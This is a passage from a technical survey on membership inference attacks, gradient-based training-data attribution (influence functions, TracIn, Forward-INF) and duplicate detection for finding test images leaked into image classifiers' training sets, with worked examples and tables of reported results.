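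On Purchase-100, the inverse-Hessian attack found more than seven times as many members as LiRA at the strict threshold, without using any reference models. On the two image datasets the two attacks performed similarly, though LiRA did better on the digits. Self-influence performed almost exactly as well as the loss threshold throughout, so weighting an example's own gradient by curvature did not help here.

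Suri and colleagues then measured what each term contributes, on a smaller version of Purchase-100 whose models overfit more:

| Terms in the score | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Newton step | 0.591 | 0.09% |
| Alignment with the remaining data | 0.704 | 0.70% |
| Both | 0.779 | 16.65% |
| Both, and the loss | 0.791 | 19.00% |

The size of the step does about as well as a loss threshold, which had an AUC of 0.589 on these models. Alignment does much better, as the algebra suggests. The noise in the alignment grows with the length of $b$, so non-members with a long step sometimes get a member-like alignment by chance. Subtracting $\|b\|^2/n$ lowers the scores of exactly these examples, which would explain the jump at the strict threshold when the terms are combined.

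### What the attack needs

To compute $r$, the tester must know every other training example. If any are missing, the candidate might appear to explain the gradient imbalance they leave. Suppose the list in the example is 0, 1 and 2, so the weight is 1, but the tester knows only 0 and 1, whose gradients sum to 1. The number 2.5, which is not on the list, has a gradient of −1.5 and scores 0.75, so it looks like a member.

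On the smaller Purchase-100, Suri and colleagues computed $r$ from random fractions of the remaining training data:

| Share of the other training examples known | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.09% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.17% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 1.59% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.11% |

LiRA's AUC on these models was 0.743, so losing a tenth of the records removes the advantage in AUC. With a fifth of the records, the attack does slightly worse than the loss threshold.

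The attack's advantage could come from the weights or from the extra knowledge. As a control, Suri and colleagues ran a loss-based test that used the same knowledge, training 100 reference models on the remaining data for each of 1,000 records. It reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack, and they conclude that most of the gain comes from the weights. But the control evidently used the extra knowledge poorly, because ordinary LiRA scored 0.767 on the same records without it, so the comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion.

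The models in these experiments are also tiny. The FashionMNIST network has six hidden units and about 4,800 weights, the Purchase-100 network has about 22,500 weights, and the digit classifier is a logistic regression. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, far too many for an exact Hessian. The conjugate gradient method gave almost the same accuracy without an exact Hessian, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the Purchase-100 network. Scoring 10,000 records at that speed would take almost ten days.

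The attack did worse than LiRA even on a moderately larger network. On a four-layer network for the smaller Purchase-100, its AUC was 0.691 and LiRA's was 0.843. Raising the damping from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the attack's AUC to 0.768 and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.16% to 12.12%, above LiRA's 9.09%. Suri and colleagues do not know how to choose the damping before an audit, when the tester has no labelled members to tune it on.

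The theory assumes a quadratic loss around the minimum, training that has settled there, and a Hessian and minimum loss that do not change when one example is removed. It also requires the training loss at the minimum to be above zero, because $v$ is proportional to that loss and the ratio divides by $v$. Image classifiers that fit their training set almost perfectly come close to violating this condition. Suri and colleagues show that the best test needs the weights, but say it remains unclear how much better it is than the best test without them.

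An independent comparison by Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, found mixed results. They fine-tuned large pretrained image networks on new images. When they trained only the last layer, which keeps the Hessian small, LiRA did best in most settings. The inverse-Hessian attack did clearly better on PatchCamelyon, a two-class dataset of tissue images, when the training set was large. Bai and colleagues attribute that lead to the attack's access to all the other training records.

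Someone who has all those records rarely needs this attack to find leaked test images, because they can search the training set for copies. The attack might still help an auditor check whether a developer left something out of the training set it handed over, but several images could be missing at once, and the attack fails in that case.

The case for using weights is clearer when the tester has checkpoints from successive training steps. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives the likelihood ratio for an example used in exactly one of the observed updates, and the ratio depends only on that update. As with GLiR, examples with unusual gradients are the easiest to detect, and the tester needs weights that developers seldom save.

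### ImpMIA: rebuilding the weights from candidate images

ImpMIA, which Golbari and colleagues revised in 2026, tests which candidate images could have produced the weights. It needs neither a Hessian nor reference models.

The idea comes from the theory of implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making the weights larger, which makes the predictions more confident. The weight vector then keeps growing in length while its direction converges.

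Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, restate a theorem about where training settles. The theorem covers homogeneous ReLU networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. It also assumes that training takes infinitely small steps. The margin of image $i$, written $m_i(\theta)$, is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class.

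According to the theorem, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained problem: find the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. Those conditions imply, in the simplified form that ImpMIA uses,

$$\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \nabla_\theta\, m_i(\theta), \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0 ,$$

where the sum runs over the training images. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is zero for every image whose margin is above the minimum. Up to scale, the weights are therefore a weighted sum of the margin gradients of the training images that lie closest to the decision boundary.

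Weight decay gives a shorter route to a similar equation. If training minimises the summed loss plus $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ and reaches a point where the total gradient is zero, then $\delta\theta$ equals minus the sum of the loss gradients. With two classes, the loss gradient on an image is $-(1-p_i)$ times its margin gradient, where $p_i$ is the probability of the true class, so

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\delta} \sum_i (1 - p_i)\, \nabla_\theta\, m_i(\theta).$$

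An image that the model classifies with 90% confidence has a coefficient 100 times that of one it classifies with 99.9% confidence. The method should therefore be best at finding training images that the model classifies correctly but by a small margin. A loss threshold instead flags the most confident predictions first.

Unlike the loss gradient, the margin gradient does not shrink towards zero as a prediction becomes confident. ImpMIA tests whether the weights contain the direction of the margin gradient.

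In practice the tester knows the weights but not the training images, and starts from a candidate pool that contains members and non-members. The equation then has one unknown coefficient per candidate. Golbari and colleagues solve it as follows:

1. Discard the candidates that the model misclassifies, since members are usually classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 this removes between 4% and 25% of the pool. Add a mirrored copy of each remaining image, because training usually includes random flips.
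2. Compute the margin gradient of each image with respect to the weights.
3. Divide the weights into blocks of about 150,000, keeping weights from the same layer and filter together. In each block, centre and rescale the gradients and the weights.
4. For each block, search for the coefficients whose weighted sum of gradients points in the direction closest to that of the weights, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Penalise negative coefficients, and give less weight to images with a large margin.
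5. Put the coefficients from all the blocks on a common scale. For each image, average them after removing the highest and lowest values, and also compare their mean with their spread, so that images with consistently high coefficients score best.
6. Adjust the scores slightly for the image's margin and its class, and rank the images. A high score indicates a member.

The method uses blocks partly to limit memory use, since the gradients of a ResNet-18 for 50,000 candidates contain more than 500 billion numbers, or about two terabytes. The blocks also make the result more reliable. Each one gives a separate estimate of an image's coefficient, and a non-member that gets a high coefficient in one block by accident is unlikely to get one in most of the others. The adjustments in the last step matter less, raising the share of CIFAR-10 members found without any false positives from 1.23% to 1.41%.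 The whole procedure takes 12 to 16 hours on one high-end graphics card for a pool of 50,000 to 80,000 images.

With two weights and two candidates, the equation can be solved by hand. Suppose the weights are $(4.1, 1.7)$, the margin gradient of candidate A is $(2, 1)$ and that of candidate B is $(1, -3)$. The coefficients have to satisfy

$$2\alpha_A + \alpha_B = 4.1, \qquad \alpha_A - 3\alpha_B = 1.7,$$

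which gives $\alpha_A = 2$ and $\alpha_B = 0.1$. A accounts for nearly all of the weights, so the tester would call A a member and B a non-member, even though B has the longer gradient.

A solution like this is unique if there are more weights than candidates and no candidate's gradient is a combination of the others. Real networks usually have many more weights than there are candidates, though a single block may not. The equation holds only approximately for real networks. A ResNet-18 does not meet the conditions of the theorem, and Golbari and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the coefficients are still informative. Removing weight decay from training did not hurt the attack. At an FPR of 0.01%, it found 2.93% of the CIFAR-10 members without weight decay and 2.76% with it.

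These low percentages fit the theory, because most members have a large margin and should get a coefficient near zero. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an image was not in the training set. In plots for several CIFAR-100 classes, nearly all members with high coefficients lie a short distance from the decision boundary. Images right at the boundary are more often non-members, because training pushes members away from it.

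Implicit bias does not always make the weights more informative than the outputs. Smorodinsky and colleagues use the same theorem to prove that a two-layer network's outputs alone can reveal membership if the training images, treated as vectors of pixel values, are nearly orthogonal. The output on every training image then has an absolute value exactly equal to the minimum margin, while the output on a fresh image is much closer to zero. The condition is very restrictive. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the proof needs far fewer than $\sqrt{d}$ training images, or far fewer than about 55 at the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. Still, Smorodinsky and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments outside these conditions, including on MNIST.

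### The candidate pool

ImpMIA needs a pool that contains at least part of the training set. If important members are missing, solving the equation assigns their contribution to other images. Suppose candidate A is not in the pool, and another non-member, C, has the margin gradient $(1, 1)$. Solving for B and C gives $\alpha_B = 0.6$ and $\alpha_C = 3.5$. C now looks like a member because its gradient points in roughly the same direction as A's.

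Golbari and colleagues measured how performance on CIFAR-10 depends on the share of the training set that the pool covers:

| Share of the training set in the pool | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 6.80% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 5.34% |
| 25% | 0.79 | 3.49% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 3.01% |

The decline is much more gradual than that of the inverse-Hessian attack, which lost more than three quarters of its detections at a strict threshold when 10% of the records were missing. When the tester knows neither the training settings nor the share of members in the pool, and the pool also contains images from other sources, ImpMIA with full coverage finds more members at strict thresholds than reference-model tests do. It loses that advantage at 10% coverage. If only the training settings are unknown, LiRA finds more members even when ImpMIA has full coverage.

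Coverage can be far lower than this in a search for leaked test images. If 100 images from a test set of 10,000 ended up in a training set of 50,000 and the tester uses only the test set as the pool, the pool covers 0.2% of the training set, a fiftieth of the lowest coverage in the table. The method suits cases where the developers say they trained on a public dataset and the tester suspects they added the test set, because the tester can then put both in the pool and cover nearly all of the training set.

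Near-duplicates make the coefficients harder to interpret. If C in the example were a cropped copy of A, its high coefficient would correctly indicate leakage, even though C itself is a non-member. If A and an exact duplicate are both in the pool, their gradients are identical, and the equation determines only the sum of their coefficients. A sum of 2 could appear as 1 and 1, or as 2 and 0. The tester may then see two moderate scores instead of one high score, and has to compare the images to find out why.

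## Finding the training image that a test image copies

A tester who has the whole training set can use a pair score to look for the leaked copy itself. The gradient-based pair scores use the same per-example gradients as the membership tests.

### Influence and TracIn

Giving a training image a little extra weight changes the trained model and therefore its loss on the test image. By the derivation behind self-influence, that change is proportional to

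$$I(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}} .$$

With the minus sign dropped as before, a positive score means the training image lowers the loss on the test image. An exact copy with the same label has the same gradient as the test image, so its score equals the test image's self-influence.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the training process. In its ideal form, a training image's score is the total fall in the test image's loss over the steps that used that training image. If each step uses a single image, the scores of all the training images add up to the total fall in the test image's loss. For example, an untrained ten-class network has a loss of about 2.3, so if the trained network has a loss of 0.1 on the test image,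 the scores add up to about 2.2.

To record this, the developer would have to choose the test image before training starts. TracIn therefore makes two approximations. It replaces the actual fall in loss from a step of size $\eta$ with the first-order estimate, $\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}$. And instead of every step, the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints $\theta_c$:

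$$\text{TracIn}(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_c \eta_c\; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_c) \cdot g_{\text{train}}(\theta_c) .$$

On a small MNIST network, the first approximation was accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The choice of checkpoints matters more. Gradients are small late in training, and Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

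A tester without checkpoints could retrain the model to get them, but retraining might change the ranking of training images. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small MNIST network twice, changing only the order of two images. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

Both pair scores also take a lot of computation because they need a gradient for every training image, and TracIn needs these gradients at every checkpoint. On a vision transformer, a common type of image network, Ko and colleagues found that computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long and five times as much memory as computing the output.

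### Forward-INF and the mirrored influence hypothesis

To avoid computing most of these gradients, Ko and colleagues reverse the roles of the training and test images. Influence normally means how the loss on a test image would change if training had left out a certain training image. They instead consider how the loss on the training image would change if training had included the test image. Under the mirrored influence hypothesis, the two quantities are correlated, so ranking the training images by the second gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the first.

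The two pair scores above are exactly symmetric. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the two images leaves $g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$ unchanged, and a dot product doesn't depend on order either. Whether the symmetry also holds for real retraining has to be tested. With logistic regression, where training always ends at the same weights, Ko and colleagues measured correlations between the two directions of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on two simpler datasets.

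The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Randomness in training outweighs the effect of a single image, so Ko and colleagues compared 30 groups of training images, with the share of wrong labels rising from 0% to 100% across the groups. The correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.86, and it ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 as they varied the overall share of wrong labels. But a group full of wrong labels should look harmful in both directions, so a high correlation across such groups is weak evidence about pairs of single, correctly labelled images.

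Their method, Forward-INF, works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and take a few steps of gradient ascent on the test image, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_k; z_{\text{test}})$. This raises its loss, so the network partly unlearns the image.
2. Run every training image through both the original and the altered network, and note its loss in each.
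3. Rank the training images by how much their loss rose.

The first step uses gradients, but only on the test image. The second step needs only forward passes, in which the network computes its output from an image. The losses in the original network are the same for every test image, so the tester has to compute them only once.

Ko and colleagues use gradient ascent on the test image, although the hypothesis is about training on it, which would mean gradient descent. They chose ascent because a well-trained network usually has a small gradient on the test image already, so further training on it would hardly change the losses on other images.

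The tester needs to tune the number of steps and the step size $\alpha$, but can do this without knowing of any real leak. Any training image can be used as a test image, and the method should then match it to itself.

### The simulated leak

Ko and colleagues tested the pair scores in the same way, by drawing the "test" images from the training set. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. For the influence function they used LiSSA, the recursive solver, with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps, and for TracIn they used one, three or five checkpoints. The table gives the share of test images whose copy came first, or among the first 10 or 100, and the computing time per test image:

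| Method | CIFAR-10: first | Top 10 | Minutes | CIFAR-100: first | Top 100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, 100 steps | 30% | 45% | 10 | 0% | 20% | 38 |
| Influence, 1,000 steps | 45% | 50% | 15 | 0% | 25% | 92 |
| Influence, 10,000 steps | 0% | 0% | 72 | 0% | 0% | 570 |
| TracIn, 1 checkpoint | 2% | 7% | 12 | 6% | 19% | 43 |
| TracIn, 3 checkpoints | 6% | 14% | 36 | 9% | 20% | 130 |
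| TracIn, 5 checkpoints | 6% | 14% | 60 | 10% | 19% | 215 |
| Forward-INF | 100% | 100% | 0.3 | 95% | 100% | 1.5 |

Forward-INF is much more accurate and much faster than the other methods. At these speeds, checking 10,000 test images against CIFAR-10 would take about 50 hours with Forward-INF and 83 days with TracIn using one checkpoint.

It is unclear how many test images these percentages are based on. Ko and colleagues state that they picked 20 at random because the older methods are slow. With 20 images, every percentage would be a multiple of five, but TracIn's scores include 2%, 6% and 7%. If Forward-INF's perfect score comes from 20 images, its true detection rate could be as low as about 86%.

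In a second, apparently larger experiment, Ko and colleagues tuned Forward-INF on 25 to 150 known copies for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Forward-INF found every copy in each case. They give 25 as 5% of the images, which implies about 500 in total.

Detection was less complete on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a ResNet-18, Forward-INF ranked 88% of the copies first, while the influence function with 100 steps found none. Forward-INF also had 88% of the copies in its top five, so the ones it missed ranked below fifth. Ko and colleagues suspect that unlearning one image disturbs more of the network when the dataset is larger and more varied.

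### Why more solver steps made influence worse

Running the solver for 10,000 steps found no copies, even though more steps should bring the influence estimate closer to the exact value. In a direction with rescaled curvature $\lambda$, each step of LiSSA's recursion multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \lambda$, so the error shrinks only if $\lambda$ is between 0 and 2.

A value just outside this range does little harm at first. If $\lambda = 2.001$, the error grows by 0.1% per step, so it is 1.1 times as large after 100 steps, 2.7 times after 1,000 and about 22,000 times after 10,000. This would explain why the influence function works to some extent on CIFAR-10 with 100 and 1,000 steps but fails completely with more. Ko and colleagues also attribute the failure to large networks rarely meeting a convergence condition at every step.

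Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, saw a milder version of this on a small MNIST network. They estimate influence with a similar series of small training steps. With a large step size, accuracy improved quickly and then declined with more steps. They also note that negative curvature makes the series diverge unless the tester adds enough damping.

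The LiSSA solver sometimes works on networks of this size. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to find mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. With 20% of the labels wrong, 96% of the images in the top 1% of LiSSA's ranking were mislabelled, compared with 81% for TracIn.

Finding copies is a different task from finding harmful images, and an accurate influence estimate may not help much with it. On a logistic regression where Li and colleagues could compute everything exactly, the ranking by inverse-Hessian influence was almost unrelated to the ranking by the effect of one gradient step.

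### Why the dot product misses the copy

The influence function and TracIn also share a weakness that no solver can repair. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as on how well they align. Suppose the gradient on the test image is $(0.1, 0)$:

| Training image | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Unrelated image | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.71 |

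The unrelated image gets ten times the score of the copy because its gradient is 14 times as long. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients being compared, so it depends only on their alignment and ranks the copy above the unrelated image.

Leaked images are especially likely to be outranked in this way. The network has trained on the copy, so the copy's gradient is usually small, while the images the network fits worst have the largest gradients. Ko and colleagues give the same reason for TracIn's poor results. TracIn often found images that looked like the test image, but many had larger gradients than the copy.

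Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, had already documented the problem. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, and checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model had predicted for the test example. In a harder version, they merged the classes into two before training and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the right original class. The average success rates were:

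| Score | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Influence function, normalised | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

On CIFAR-10, the influence function and the dot product returned the same few training images with very large gradients, whatever the test image showed. Normalising the influence function helped a lot, but the normalised version still did worse than plain cosine similarity.

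The same fix works for TracIn. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) divides each gradient by its length at every checkpoint, which makes the score a sum of cosine similarities.

Ko and colleagues did not include a cosine score in their comparison. An exact copy with the same label has a cosine of 1, which no other image can exceed, so TracIn with normalised gradients should have found almost every copy, even with one checkpoint. TracIn's low figures are therefore evidence against using the dot product to find copies, but not against using gradients.

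### Why Forward-INF finds it

With one very small step, Forward-INF would fail in the same way, because a step of size $\alpha$ that raises the test image's loss changes a training image's loss by about $\alpha\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}$, which is again the dot product. Forward-INF must therefore succeed because its steps are large enough, or numerous enough, to make this approximation inaccurate.

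Suppose a network with two classes gives the leaked copy's true class a probability of 90%, and an unrelated training image's true class 50%. Gradient ascent lowers the log-odds of the test image, and so of its copy, by some amount $d$. It lowers the log-odds of the unrelated image by half as much. Their losses then rise by:

| Fall in the copy's log-odds, $d$ | Rise in loss, copy | Rise in loss, unrelated image |
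|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 1.89 |

At first the unrelated image's loss rises faster than the copy's, because the network classifies the copy confidently and the loss of a confidently classified image is nearly flat. Once the network's confidence in the copy drops, the copy's loss rises faster and overtakes the unrelated image's. Ko and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which ascent makes the network underfit images that resemble the test image.

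This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ko and colleagues also report that descent worked about as well as ascent in their experiments. In this example, the copy's loss starts at 0.1, so descent could lower it by at most 0.1.

Results for text favour ascent over descent. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to small language models trained on encyclopedia abstracts. To judge a ranking, the researchers took one training step on its top three passages and measured how much the probability of the text in question changed. The change was 23% for the descent ranking and 83% for the ascent ranking. Ranking passages by the difference between the model altered by ascent and the one altered by descent gave the largest change, 101%.

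### Leaks that the simulation leaves out

The copies in the simulated leak were identical to the test images, so comparing pixels would have found them all without using the model. The task is also easy for Forward-INF, because it raises the loss on the same image it has to find, and it fails only if another image's loss rises more.

Even if a copy ranks first, that doesn't show that the model trained on it. Two identical images with the same label have the same loss in any network, so gradient ascent on one raises the loss on the other by the same amount, even if neither was in the training set. Garima and colleagues also note that a tester can compute TracIn for images that training never used. These scores can locate a copy in the files that a developer hands over, but they can't confirm that the developer trained on those files.

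A search by cosine can also miss the copy if its label differs from the test image's, because the two gradients can then point in nearly opposite directions. For example, a three-class network that has learned the copy's training label might give the classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the test set assigns the picture to the second class, the last-layer gradients for the two labels have a cosine of −0.86, which would put the copy near the bottom of the ranking.

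As a simple precaution, the tester can compute the test image's gradient with the label that the model predicts, as Hanawa and colleagues did. If the model has memorised the copy's label, it will usually predict the same label for the test image, and the cosine returns to nearly 1. For Forward-INF, the tester could also use the predicted label, or could rank images by the absolute change in loss, as Berdoz and colleagues do.

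Real leaks also include crops, recoloured versions and other near-duplicates, but there is little evidence on these. Ko and colleagues tested Forward-INF on pairs of CIFAR-100 images that Feldman and Zhang had found in 2020 by retraining many networks. In each pair, memorising the training image helps the network classify the test image, and most of the strongest pairs are near-duplicates. Forward-INF picked the paired training image in the examples that Ko and colleagues show, but they do not report its overall success rate.

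In language models, gradient cosine can fail to find the original of an inexact copy. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used it to search for the original of a rewritten training example among five candidates with similar wording. It found the original 99.3% of the time when another model had paraphrased both the question and the answer, but only 21.8% of the time when the model under test had written a new answer to the paraphrased question. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A cropped photograph with its original label is probably closer to the first case, but only an experiment on images could settle that.

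Every test image in the simulation also had a copy in the training set. In a real audit, most test images have no copy, but the ranking still puts some training image first. The tester then needs a score threshold or a person to check each top pair, and the top-$k$ detection rate does not measure false alarms.

### Newer attribution methods

Work since 2024 has extended both approaches, mostly to tasks other than finding copies. Ma and Nyarko do the heavy computation in advance by simulating how each training example shifts the weights and storing the result. They can then score any new test image with forward passes alone. This would suit an auditor with many test images and a small training set. On the MNIST network, their scores did at least as well as earlier methods, but had a correlation of only 0.02 with the actual effect of removing single images.

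Unlearning has also been applied to diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on a picture of an object, used the model to generate a new picture, and searched for the fine-tuning picture among up to 20,000 candidates. Forward-INF ranked it first for all 20 objects they tried. This test is harder than the simulated leak in one respect, because the generated picture is not a copy of the fine-tuning picture.

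*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) warns that simply maximising the loss on one picture can make a model forget unrelated things. Berdoz and colleagues limit this forgetting by making smaller changes to the weights that matter most for the training data. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) continues this line of work.

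A convincing top-ranked match is weak evidence that any of these methods has measured influence. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), general-purpose image encoders that never use the model under test also ranked plausible training images first, but removing those images had relatively little effect on the model. Someone looking for leaked copies needs the matching image more than a measure of its influence, so these encoders may work better for that purpose than a gradient method that takes hours.

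## Duplicates in image datasets and their effect on the scores

A tester who has the training set can look for leaked copies by comparing the images directly, without using the model. This check should come first because it is fast and works whether or not the model memorised the copy. If each image has an embedding of 512 numbers, comparing 10,000 test images with 50,000 training images takes about 256 billion multiplications, which a graphics card finishes in seconds, while Forward-INF would need about 50 hours.

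### Comparing files, pixels and embeddings

A file hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never share one. But saving a picture again at another compression level changes its bytes and therefore its hash.

Hashing the decoded pixels catches files that store the same picture in different ways, and it can find many duplicates that file hashes miss. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an example from MalNet-Tiny, a collection of images made by drawing each byte of a program as a pixel and used to train classifiers to recognise types of malware. Its creators had discarded every app whose file hash they already had, but 14.9% of the test images were still pixel-identical to a training image. This happened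 because apps that differ only in, say, a signing certificate contain the same code and produce the same picture.

A perceptual hash changes little when an image is altered slightly. To compute one kind, the difference hash, a program shrinks the image to a 9-by-8 greyscale grid and records which pixel in each pair of horizontal neighbours is brighter, which gives 64 bits. Resizing or recompressing the image flips few of these bits, so testers treat two images as copies if their hashes differ in at most a few. If the limit is two bits, the program can search quickly by cutting each hash into three pieces and comparing only images that share a piece, because two hashes that differ in at most two bits must match on at least one piece.

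The hard part is choosing how many bits the hashes of two duplicates may differ by. In the cheese archive, Leis and Ma counted two pictures as a match only if two kinds of perceptual hash each agreed to within two bits. In a sample of 400 matches that MD5 had missed, the median pixel correlation between paired pictures was 0.9996. The pairs that a four-bit rule would have added had a median correlation of 0.63, so many were probably different photographs. In a collection of face photographs, *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) removes 11.7% of images as duplicates at a threshold of five bits and 19.8% at nine.

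Pictures that all share one layout defeat perceptual hashing. Vangala and colleagues tried a difference hash with a five-bit threshold on a set of chest X-rays in which neither file hashes nor pixel comparisons found any copies, and it flagged 93% of the test images. For their brain scans they therefore compared pixels directly. They shrank each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, subtracted its average brightness to get a vector $a$, and computed the correlation with another image's vector $b$:

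$$\rho = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} .$$

Differences in brightness and contrast don't affect the correlation between two images' pixel values. For example, the pixel values 10, 20, 30 and 30, 50, 70 have a correlation of 1. With a threshold of 0.98, the method flagged none of the chest X-rays and 460 of the 1,600 brain scans in the test set. With a threshold of 0.995, it still flagged 432 of the brain scans.

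Correlation compares pixels at the same position, so it can miss duplicates that have been cropped, flipped or rotated. Embeddings handle these better. Barz and Denzler trained a small network on randomly altered CIFAR training images so that its features would largely ignore such changes, then used them to find the training image closest to each test image. Ramos and colleagues compared pretrained networks on altered photographs. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, did well on crops, mirror images and resized copies. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, was the most robust to colour changes but did worse on crops and rotations.

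Because of this tolerance, different pictures of similar things also get similar embeddings. Many of the near-identical pairs that Ramos and colleagues found show the same person or object in different poses. *FineVision* used a network trained specifically to recognise copies, with a strict cosine threshold of 0.95, but did not treat a match as definitive evidence of contamination. The released collection included the flagged images.

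Combining the methods gives better results than any one of them. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) finds 8,922 candidate pairs with a loose perceptual hash and confirms 5,786 of them by requiring a pixel correlation of at least 0.95. *ViCo* (2026) cleans the training data for a chart-drawing model with MD5, then a perceptual hash with a four-bit threshold, then CLIP embeddings with a cosine threshold of only 0.88. The last step discards charts that merely look alike. That is acceptable for a developer, who loses one training image per false match, but not for an auditor who wants to prove a leak.

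### How common copies are

Barz and Denzler sorted the nearest pairs of images by distance, and one person judged them until 20 in a row were different pictures. They found training copies of 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images. Including copies within the test sets, 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so exact matching would have missed all of its copies.

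Even this careful search missed some duplicates. *Watertight Data Splits* (Whitton, 2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, combined several similarity measures and raised the number of known duplicates in CIFAR-10 from 286 to 482. For CIFAR-100, the number rose by only about 4%. Barz and Denzler also mention an earlier estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10, more than twice their own, so estimates of the duplicate rate differ even for this heavily studied test set.

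The rates below are for copies in the training set, including near-duplicates. LAION is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train large models.

| Test images | Training images | Criterion | Share with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same dataset | Nearest neighbours, checked by a person | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same dataset | Nearest neighbours, checked by a person | 8.9% |
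| ImageNet validation set | Same dataset | CLIP cosine of at least 0.95 | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | LAION | CLIP cosine of at least 0.95 | 4.6% |
| OpenImages | LAION | CLIP cosine of at least 0.95 | 10.7% |
| Brain tumours, larger collection | Same dataset | Pixel correlation of at least 0.98 | 28.8% |
| Brain tumours, smaller collection | Same dataset | Pixel correlation of at least 0.98 | 65.7% |
| Malware, MalNet-Tiny | Same dataset | Perceptual hash within 4 bits | 36.2% |
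| Malware, MaleVis | Same dataset | Perceptual hash within 4 bits | 50.6% |

None of the copies in the larger brain-tumour collection were byte-identical. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* reports a duplicate rate of 35.6% for a slightly larger version of that collection, using a looser correlation threshold. Patients overlap even more than images do. Of the test images this audit could trace to a patient, 97% came from one who also appears in the training set. Removing copies and images from shared patients left 773 of the 1,600 test images.

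### How much copies change the accuracy

Suppose a share $q$ of the test images has a copy in training, and the model's accuracy is $A_L$ on these and $A_C$ on the rest. The reported accuracy is then $qA_L + (1-q)A_C$, which exceeds the accuracy on the clean images by

$$q\,(A_L - A_C) .$$

A high leakage rate therefore matters only if the model does much better on the leaked images, as it does on CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler's ResNet-110 had an error rate of 26.1% on the whole test set and 2.9% on the images with a copy in training. This implies an error rate of 28.3% on the rest, 2.3 points above the reported figure. Barz and Denzler also made a new test set, ciFAIR, by replacing the duplicates with new pictures from the same source. The error rate on ciFAIR was 29.2%, so the new pictures are probably slightly harder than the original ones that had no copy in training.

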